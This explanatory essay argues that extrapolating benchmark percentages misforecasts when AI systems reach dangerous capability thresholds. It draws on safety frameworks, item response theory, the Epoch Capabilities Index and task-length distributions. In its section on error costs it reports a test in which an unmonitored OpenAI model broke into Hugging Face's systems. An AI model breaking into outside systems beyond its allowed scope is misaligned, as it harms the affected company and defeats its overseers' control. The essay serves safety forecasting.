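# Why percent-of-benchmark progress misleads forecasts of dangerous AI capability thresholds

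## Benchmark percentages, danger thresholds and the forecast that joins them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An AI system's benchmark score is the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. Several AI developers have also defined dangerous capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a system could do serious harm and stronger safeguards are due. A forecast can combine the two by treating the score as a measure of how close a system is to a threshold. On this reading, a system that scores 90% on a test of hacking skill is nine tenths of the way to being a dangerous hacker, and extending the trend in earlier scores gives a date for reaching the threshold. Such forecasts may make danger look systematically closer than it is, depending on what the percentage counts and what the thresholds require.

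### What a score counts

If a benchmark has 200 tasks and a system completes 140 of them, it scores 70%. Most benchmarks count every task equally, whether a human expert would need five minutes for it or a week. The builders choose the tasks, and they can only include ones that someone can write down and grade. A score therefore depends on the builders' choices as well as on the system. If they added 200 tasks that every recent system can do, the same system would complete 340 of 400 and score 85%. If they instead added 200 tasks that no system can do, it would score 35%.

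Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that leading systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. The September 2026 announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A successor could gain at most two points on that FrontierMath tier and none on ExploitBench, however much stronger it was. A full score is the limit of what the test can measure, and that limit may be well below or well above the level of ability that worries people.

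### What a threshold requires

Thresholds come from company policies on catastrophic risk, usually called safety frameworks. Twelve AI companies published one after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the core of a good framework as a set of if-then rules that require a matching level of protection if a measurable sign of risk reaches a certain level.

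Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a threshold for the automation of AI research itself in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest in December. The threshold is reached if models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also reached if AI progress accelerates, plausibly because of automated research, to the point where one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by something like 81.

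OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, with no human stepping in, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target, given only the broad goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, as Constantin (2026) reported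 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still sorts its evaluations by High and Critical.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One level in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework is reached when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale.

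These thresholds describe effects on real targets or on the pace of a whole field, not test scores, so somebody has to judge whether a given model could produce those effects. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle the matter. The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Forecasters therefore have to estimate the distance to thresholds that even the people who set them have defined only roughly.

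### The forecast as a formula

The percent-of-benchmark forecast ignores this difficulty. It treats the score as the fraction of the way to the threshold and extends it in a straight line:

months left = (100 − score) / points gained per month

In an invented example, the best system scored 40% on a benchmark of 200 hacking tasks in January and 70% in July, a gain of 5 points a month. With 30 points to go, the formula gives 30 / 5 = 6 months, so the forecaster predicts that AI will cross the threshold for dangerous hacking next January.

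A forecast overstates nearness when it predicts that a system will cross the threshold earlier than one actually does, and understates nearness when it predicts a later date. The invented forecast could make either error. The remaining tasks may be much harder, so that systems gain only 1 point a month from July on. Full marks would then be 30 months away instead of six, and if full marks do coincide with the threshold, the forecast would have overstated nearness by two years. Alternatively, a system that can do 60% of these tasks may already be able to cause serious harm. At 5 points a month, the best system passed 60% in May, so the forecast would place the danger six months away when it had already begun two months earlier.

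Writing out the true wait shows where the errors enter. Let *s* be today's score, let *t* be the score at which a system in fact crosses the threshold, and let *m*(*k*) be the number of months it takes to gain the *k*-th point. Then, as long as *t* is above *s*:

true wait = *m*(*s* + 1) + *m*(*s* + 2) + … + *m*(*t*)

The forecast sets *t* to 100 and gives every *m* the average value of the recent past, which conflates three separate things. The score *s* is public. The *m* terms depend on how difficult the still-failed tasks are and on how much money and computing power developers bring to them, and the score contains no direct information about these factors. Nobody has measured *t*, which links the test to the threshold in the world, and it may not exist. If serious harm requires some ability that no task on the list tests, such as working for weeks without detection, a system can score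 100% and still fall short of the threshold.

The forecast also depends on which tasks the benchmark's builders choose. Adding the 200 impossible tasks lowers the January score to 20% and the July score to 35%. The gain is then 2.5 points a month and the gap is 65 points, so the formula gives 26 months instead of 6. Adding the 200 easy tasks instead leaves the date unchanged, because it halves both the gap and the monthly gain, but it raises the July score to 85%, which looks more alarming.

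These forecast dates matter because people act on them. Safeguards take time to build, so developers need some idea of when they will need them, and in one case a forecast is now part of the threshold. Anthropic's test for accelerating research counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. According to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models.

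### A percentage for the road to general intelligence

The clearest real example of progress stated as a percentage of the way to a goal comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions. The paper defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests cover ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence testing. A system that passes all the tests scores 100% and counts as AGI under this definition. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

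| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
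| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

The formula is all too easy to apply to these numbers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in 29 months, a little over one point a month. At that rate, the missing 43 points would take about 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this extrapolation. Their only remark on timing is that a score of 100% was unlikely within the following year.

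The table shows why extending a straight line through the total is risky. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all between the two models, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Extending the line means assuming that these three will now improve at the average pace of everything else. They may stay stuck, in which case the forecast is too early. But a single invention could also deliver many of the points at once. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch one candidate for memory, an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience. The average pace of past progress is little help in predicting either outcome.

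The paper's abstract presents the two totals as concrete measures of rapid progress and of the substantial gap that remains, which invites people to read them as distances. The rest of the paper is much more careful. It calls the weights one of many possible choices and warns that the total "could be misleading" because a sum can hide a failure in an ability on which others depend. For example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total and says that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

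Developers often use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. For instance, because a model cannot remember anything between sessions, they may give it a very long text to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds contortions and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights, under which a system that cannot retain anything new loses only ten points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a convenient subset, but finds it unclear whether a system may pass by answering when prompted. This ambiguity matters for forecasts of danger because OpenAI's Critical threshold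 depends on what a model can do without human guidance.

The AGI score is the wrong measure for dangerous capabilities, as "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges. The paper lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, or do all of AI research by itself. A system might therefore have one of these capabilities at a score of 57%, or still lack it at 100%.

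### What each error costs

Overstating how close a danger is leads to premature precautions, which are expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's newest monitoring system, which checks a model's activity at every step, adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, and the company also paused training for about two weeks in the summer of 2026. Those measures may well have been justified if the danger was real, but they would be mostly wasted on a danger still years off.

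Anthropic describes a larger harm. If one developer pauses while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument is convenient for Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy promised a pause if adequate protections were not ready in time. Anthropic gave this collective problem as its reason for changing course in February 2026. Still, the argument holds for a pause based on a false alarm, which would cause this harm and add little safety. A forecaster who wrongly announces a threshold for next January will also have less credibility the following year, even with better evidence.

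If a forecast understates how near a dangerous capability is, safeguards arrive after the capability does. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Constantin, who describes the incident, does not attribute the mistake to a benchmark score, so the case illustrates the consequences of underestimating a model but not the usual cause. Stelling and colleagues point to why the consequences could be far worse in other cases. The aviation and nuclear power industries learned safety gradually, from accidents, but some harms from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from the first one.

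For the gravest risks, this makes a late warning a worse error than an early one. Even so, the caution belongs in the thresholds rather than in the forecast. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins, so that protections come due before a model is actually dangerous, because capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Others can inspect such a margin and argue about its size. If forecasters also tilt the forecast toward alarm without saying so, nobody can tell how early the warning is or how much of the margin is left.

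## What a score says about the difficulty that remains

A straight-line forecast works only if each point on a benchmark represents about the same amount of progress. Benchmark builders rarely spread tasks evenly enough across levels of difficulty for that to be true. A small improvement at a level with many tasks can therefore raise the score more than a large improvement at a level with few.

Lizka Vaintrob has called this the y-axis problem, after the vertical axis of the usual chart of scores over time. The line on such a chart can steepen or flatten purely because of how the benchmark's builders spread their tasks across levels of difficulty. Sudden jumps are just as hard to interpret. A system that gains 20 points on a test of 300 mathematics problems may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The percentage alone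 doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at the problems themselves.

### Two steps between the number and the danger

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) separates two inferences that readers of benchmark charts tend to make at once. The first is from the measurement to what it measures, such as from marks on a mathematics test to skill at answering that kind of question. The second is from that skill to what people care about, which is being good at mathematics. Rankings remain fairly reliable through both inferences. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 and Bob gets 4, Ann is probably the better mathematician, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better.

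Sometimes both steps hold. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is roughly half as fast as a professional sprinter. But the second step fails if we use the same time to measure how good someone is at football, because speed helps a footballer but ability does not rise in proportion to it.

Differences between scores have a definite meaning only if the scores lie on an interval scale, where equal differences always represent equal amounts of what is being measured. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature. Calling one system "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A system that scores zero on a benchmark can usually still do something, so a zero score does not mean zero capability.

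For dangerous capabilities, the second step can go wrong in either direction. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost perfect, with scientific discovery, where even a low success rate could change the world. Cyberattacks can resemble either. A criminal who can try a thousand targets needs only a 2% success rate to break into 20 of them, so a low score may already be alarming. But when an attack requires 50 steps in a row, most of the danger comes from the last few percentage points of reliability per step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it works about 61% of the time.

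### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

Psychologists who design exams met the first of the two problems long ago, because pupils who sit different papers still need comparable marks. Their answer is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together. The simplest version has one equation:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

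P(correct) is the chance that the test-taker completes the task, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is two units higher, and 12% when ability is two units lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the task. Chess ratings use the same mathematics, with an opponent in place of the task.

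A benchmark score is this curve averaged over all the tasks:

expected score = average of 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)) over the benchmark's tasks

A score depends on both the system's ability and the benchmark's difficulty distribution, meaning how its tasks are spread from easy to hard, so the same two systems can get very different scores on two benchmarks. In the invented example below, one system has an ability of −0.4 and another, released six months later, has an ability of 0.4. Each benchmark has 100 tasks.

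| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy tasks (difficulty −6) | 0 | 70 |
| Middling tasks (difficulty 0) | 100 | 25 |
| Very hard tasks (difficulty 6) | 0 | 5 |
| Older system's score | 40% | 80% |
| Newer system's score | 60% | 85% |
| Straight-line forecast of full marks | 12 months | 18 months |
| Time to 99% if ability keeps rising at the same pace | 31 months | 53 months |

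The scores on benchmark A suggest fast progress with a long way to go, and those on benchmark B suggest slow progress with little left to gain, though both reflect the same improvement. The formula also gives a later date for benchmark B, even though its score is higher. Both forecasts are far too early, even though ability never slows down in this example. On benchmark A, the newer system already succeeds at most tasks, so further improvement has fewer failures left to remove. On benchmark B, the last five points require solving far harder tasks, which can't be inferred from a score of 85%.

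The error reverses at the bottom of the curve. Suppose systems had scored 2% and then 4% on benchmark A, six months apart. A straight line through those scores reaches 50% more than ten years later, but if ability keeps rising at the same steady pace, it takes two years. Percent-of-benchmark forecasts therefore tend to make full marks look too close when scores are high, and middling marks look too far away when scores are low. Which error matters depends on where the danger threshold is, and that can't be determined from the curve.

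Item response theory can partly measure the difficulty that remains in a benchmark. It adjusts estimates of task difficulty and system strength together until they fit a table of passes and failures. A task that only strong systems pass is rated hard, and a system that passes hard tasks is rated strong. Forecasters particularly want to know about the tasks that no system has passed, but for those any sufficiently high difficulty fits the table equally well. The data therefore give a lower limit on their difficulty but no upper limit.

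### One scale for many benchmarks

The most developed attempt to get round the limits of single benchmarks comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It treats each whole benchmark as if it were one exam question and adds a slope to the equation:

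expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a system should score 50%. Its slope, which is how fast scores rise with capability, reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Scores rise quickly as systems pass a certain level if nearly all the tasks lie at that level, and slowly if the tasks range from easy to hard.

Benchmarks can be placed on a common difficulty scale when some of the same systems have taken more than one of them. If a system scores 90% on one test and 30% on another, its scores are evidence of how much harder the second test is. A newer system that has taken the second test and a third then links the third test to the first two. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because these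 do little to connect the benchmarks. They used no information about release dates or computing power, so they did not assume the steady upward trend they found.

The units of Epoch AI's current index are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to these two. The same page compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a system needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best systems were gaining 14 index points a year. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

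The index is better for forecasting than the raw percentage. It has no maximum, so it does not flatten just because models have reached the top score on an old benchmark, and it partly accounts for the difficulty of each test. Its difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest tests. Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. A forecaster who took those estimates at face value would predict that models will take longer to do well on the hardest benchmarks than they actually will.

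### How the index has done as a forecaster

Ho and colleagues tested their method on past data by extending the trend as of the start of September 2024 in a straight line over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, since OpenAI was just about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

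Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined that turn more closely. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted the results of models released after those in the data it was fitted to. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers don't train for WeirdML's strict conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, but there was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

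The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for forecasting a biological threshold, because nobody can check laboratory work the way they check a program.

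The newest check is the cleanest because Epoch AI published its forecast before the result. Using data from September 1, 2026, it projected that a record-setting model released around November 12 would score 168, with a 90% chance of falling between 164.5 and 174.1. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That score is just below the top of the range and about five months ahead of the central projection. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which slightly changes old scores.

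In both 2024 and 2026, extending the straight line underestimated where systems would be on the index. Two cases are too few for a rule, and both concern the index rather than any dangerous capability, but they count against the idea that extrapolating from benchmarks always predicts capabilities too early. The overstatement in the invented example came from the ceiling of a single test. A scale with no ceiling avoids that bias, and the remaining risk is that the pace of progress changes.

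### Who decided the size of a step?

Lewis accepts that the index ranks models sensibly but objects to treating its points as equal amounts of capability. The size of each step comes from the assumed curve, not from observations of AI systems. On the standard curve with a slope of 1, moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and moving from 50% to 88% as two.

Near the top of a benchmark, the amount of capability needed to gain a few more points depends heavily on the curve used to relate scores to capability. On the standard curve, going from 95% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 84%. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, in which the score rises in a straight line with capability until it hits 0% or 100%. Under that rule, going from 95% to 99% takes less than an eighth as much extra capability as going from 50% to 84%. The two versions fit the data about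 equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores, so the existing results cannot settle how much more capability a system at 95% needs to reach 99%.

The choice of curve matters less over the whole range of models because, as Lewis says, most reasonable curves would still show the broad upward trend. Lewis worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all do so. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

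A change in the set of benchmarks could then look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Builders design new tests to distinguish between current models. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark responded more sharply to small improvements, scores could still rise steadily. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, and that many of them test the multi-step reasoning at which the new models excel. Part of the acceleration in 2024 might come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis is right to call this evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if AI progress had sped up just as the tests became more sensitive.

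When Ho and colleagues included older data, they estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units on their original scale and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit. Many users had felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues point to the sparse early data and to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which may have made that step feel smaller. Lewis sees the step sizes as by-products of the equation and thinks nobody should expect them to match impressions. More scores of the same kind can't settle this disagreement, because they contain no independent measure of how big a step was.

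### What survives the objection

Epoch AI maintains in its *FAQ* that the scale is linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This is the weakest part of the defence, since it restates what Lewis disputes. Epoch AI also concedes that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. When it launched the index, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of the length of software task that systems could complete, so steady gains on the index meant exponential growth in task length.

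A better reply is that the trend changes little when different benchmarks are used. Ho and colleagues refitted their statistical model to 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers had inflated the trend by training for well-known tests. AI models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publish than on the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

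These checks rule out a few peculiar benchmarks as the cause of the result. They address Lewis's main worry less well, because every random selection comes from the same pool. If newer benchmarks as a group favour reasoning, nearly every selection will too.

Prediction is the stronger test, and predicting dates largely avoids the dispute about units. If every index value were squared, the models would stay in the same order and the straight trend would become a curve, but a forecaster who extended that curve would get the same date for the next record. The date depends on whether the pattern continues, which forecasters can check against later models, and not on whether index points are equal amounts of anything. Lewis's objection does undermine claims about size, such as the claim that AI became twice as capable in a year, or that growth in true capability, as opposed to the index, has sped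 up.

A score can support only a few conclusions. One is a ranking, if the gap between models is large enough. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, but each score had an uncertainty of about three points either way, which made them too uncertain to show which model ranked higher. Rankings also vary by subject. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places from images.

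A result can also establish that a system has reached a milestone, which is often more useful than a percentage for judging danger thresholds. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model developed the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The meaning of this result doesn't depend on the choice of curve or task mix. The result still falls short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, but an expert can compare it directly with that requirement.

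Saying that a model is "half-way to the threshold" requires equal steps, a starting point and a known end, and a benchmark score supplies none of these for the capability itself. Saying that models are "on track for the threshold by next December" doesn't require equal steps, but it does require a trend that has predicted later models well and separate evidence of the score at which the danger begins. The index offers a fairly good trend but no evidence of where the danger begins. Even for ordinary office work, a top score was a poor guide to where a practical standard lay. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to the two models that lead the index, and neither met the standard that the organisation sets for its employees.

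## When the hardest tasks hold most of the work

A score of 90% doesn't show how hard the unsolved tasks are. People who distrust benchmark percentages often argue that AI systems solve the easy tasks first, so the last few percent must hold most of the difficulty, and a system at 90% still has most of the work left to do. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model around this idea. They argue that as systems improve, easy tasks stop distinguishing between them, and the useful information comes increasingly from a "hard tail" of tasks that only a few experts can write.

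The argument is right about how much work is left, but the wait could still be short because AI systems don't improve by completing the remaining tasks at a steady rate.

### Hours of work

A distribution has a heavy tail if a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total. Wealth and the cost overruns of software projects both have heavy tails. Height does not, since the tallest tenth of adults account for only slightly more than a tenth of all adults' combined height.

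For task lengths, the two usual candidates are the lognormal and the Pareto distribution. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, so tasks more than four times as long as the median are exactly as common as tasks less than a quarter as long. A Pareto distribution follows a simple rule:

share of tasks longer than *t* = (shortest length / *t*)^*a*

The smaller *a* is, the heavier the tail. If *a* is 1, every doubling of *t* halves the share of tasks longer than *t*. With a lognormal distribution, each doubling cuts that share by a larger fraction than the one before.

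Suppose a benchmark's task lengths are lognormal, with a median of 1 hour and a log standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the tasks then take a skilled person between 8 minutes and 7.4 hours, but one in 44 takes more than 55 hours. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Tasks whose log length is below that point make up Φ(*z*) of all tasks but only Φ(*z* − 2) of all hours. The easiest 90% of tasks end at *z* = 1.28, so they take Φ(−0.72), or about 24%, of the hours.

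A human team would need about 1,480 hours to complete 200 such tasks. If it works at a constant rate and takes the easiest tasks first, it finishes 180 tasks in 350 hours and needs another 1,130 for the last 20. A manager who extrapolated linearly from the number of finished tasks would expect those 20 to take 39 hours. The heavy-tail argument is entirely correct for this team, since an estimate of the remaining time based on the percentage of tasks finished is too low by a factor of nearly 30.

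### A horizon that doubles

An AI system's score depends on which tasks it can do. Researchers often summarise this as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

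Take the simplest possible system, which solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond. Let the horizon double every 3.6 months, a little faster than the four to seven months that METR has measured, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. On the same benchmark, its progress looks like this:

| Score | Longest task it can do | Share of all hours in solved tasks | Months before or after 50% |
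|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 seconds | almost 0% | 24 before |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 0.05% | 13 before |
| 50% | 1 hour | 2% | 0 |
| 76% | 4 hours | 10% | 7 after |
| 90% | 13 hours | 24% | 13 after |
| 99% | 105 hours | 63% | 24 after |
| 99.97% | 1,000 hours | 93% | 36 after |

The system needs about 13 months to go from 50% to 90% and 11 more to reach 99%. A straight line through the first stretch rises 3 points a month, so it predicts that the system will reach 99% just 3 months after 90%, which is 8 months too early.

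Early in the climb, the error is larger and in the opposite direction. From 1% to 10%, the system gains 9 points in 11 months. At that pace the next 40 points would take 48 months, but they take 13. A forecaster who extrapolated from that pace would predict that the system reaches 50% almost three years later than it does.

The heavy tail adds little time near the top because the system's time horizon grows exponentially. The tasks between 90% and 99% account for 39% of all the hours, more than all the earlier tasks combined, but the longest is only eight times as long as the shortest, so the horizon needs just three doublings to cover that range. If the horizon instead grew by a fixed number of hours each month, at its average pace between 50% and 90%, going from 90% to 99% would take eight and a half years.

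The straight-line forecast is too short because task lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the horizon beyond the middle adds fewer tasks than the last. The share of hours in the longest tasks doesn't affect the ratio between the forecast and the actual wait. With a log standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the longest tenth of the tasks would hold 39% of the hours instead of 76%. Both waits would halve, and the forecast would still be too short by a factor of 3.6. Knowing that three quarters of the benchmark's work remains is therefore little help in predicting how long it will take.

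Real systems fail some short tasks and solve some long ones. METR's early measurements suggested that a system's horizon at 80% success was about a quarter of its horizon at 50%. If a gradual curve with that slope replaces the example's all-or-nothing rule, the system takes about 18 months to go from 50% to 90% and another 15 or 16 to reach 99%. Both waits are longer than under the all-or-nothing rule, but the pattern is the same.

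### Where the threshold lies

A system seldom becomes dangerous just as it reaches 100% on a benchmark. Suppose a system could do serious harm once it can handle four-hour hacking tasks. The system in the example reaches that length at a score of 76%, six months before it scores 90%. A forecaster who treats 100% as the threshold and extends the trend from 90% would predict danger in three months, although the system has already been able to do serious harm for six months.

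If serious harm instead takes the equivalent of 1,000 hours of skilled work, about six months for one person, the system reaches that level 23 months after it scores 90%, and the same forecast is about 19 months too early. By then its score is 99.97%, and only about two tasks in a 200-task benchmark would be long enough to show the last year of progress.

In this example, the straight line happens to be right if the dangerous tasks take about 25 hours, a length between these cases. The forecast made at 90% puts the threshold too far away if the tasks are shorter than that, and too close if they are longer. Forecasters can't tell from the score alone which case applies, but an expert's estimate of how long the harmful work would take a skilled person narrows the answer considerably.

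### How long benchmark tasks really are

The evidence that task lengths are lognormal is decent but covers only a few benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports how long human annotators thought each fix would take. The annotators estimated under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, one to four hours for 8%, and more than four hours for three tasks. A lognormal curve with a median of 19 minutes and a log standard deviation of about 0.86 matches the first two shares. It predicts about one task longer than four hours, and the three observed are too few to show a heavier tail.

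On that curve, the longest tenth of the tasks accounts for only about a third of the hours, so the example's standard deviation of 2 is much wider than the spread in this benchmark. The annotators' estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the bugs rated under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 office-style computer tasks whose completion times have a shorter tail. A quarter of the tasks take a person less than about 45 minutes, and half take less than about 90. The longest quarter starts at 137 minutes, whereas a lognormal curve through the 45- and 90-minute points would start it at about three hours. The longest task takes six hours.

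Benchmark builders affect how many of the hardest tasks are included when they choose tasks. Brand and Denain explain that SWE-bench includes only accepted fixes that also changed the project's automated tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Annotators then removed problems with unclear descriptions. Both filters exclude the long, vague jobs that take up much of an engineer's time. Systems therefore reach full marks before they can handle the hardest work in the field, and a forecaster who treats the two as the same event will expect that ability too early.

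The time a task takes humans also matters only as far as it predicts how hard the task is for AI systems. One can instead sort tasks by how many systems pass them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) did this for eight benchmarks and proposed keeping only the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. That rule removes 44% to 70% of the tasks on the benchmarks where it works. It fails on the scientific coding benchmark SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks fall in the middle band. Scores on a benchmark with such a gap won't climb smoothly. They can stall once systems pass the easy tasks, and then jump.

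### Tails that doubling does not tame

The reassuring part of the example depends on the horizon doubling steadily and on the tail thinning out on the logarithmic scale. A Pareto tail weakens the second condition. With *a* equal to 1, each doubling halves the share of tasks the system still fails, so every tenfold cut in failures takes 12 months, whether success rises from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%. With the lognormal lengths, going from 99% to 99.9% takes only eight months.

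Economists use tails like this to study whether automation will ever be complete. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) conclude that if the tail of task complexity is infinite and thick enough, there will always be enough work for humans. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail for AI research tasks, and in that model AI never automates all of them. The remaining tasks also limit progress on the research as a whole, because it depends on all of them.

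Even so, Tadepalli finds that such a tail need not prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without extra computing hardware or researchers. This requires the share of tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough relative to research effort, which means a return above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The more likely obstacle is that AI systems may not become cheaper to run quickly enough on tasks they can already do. On these estimates, AI research could speed up dramatically even if AI still couldn't do a few percent of the research tasks.

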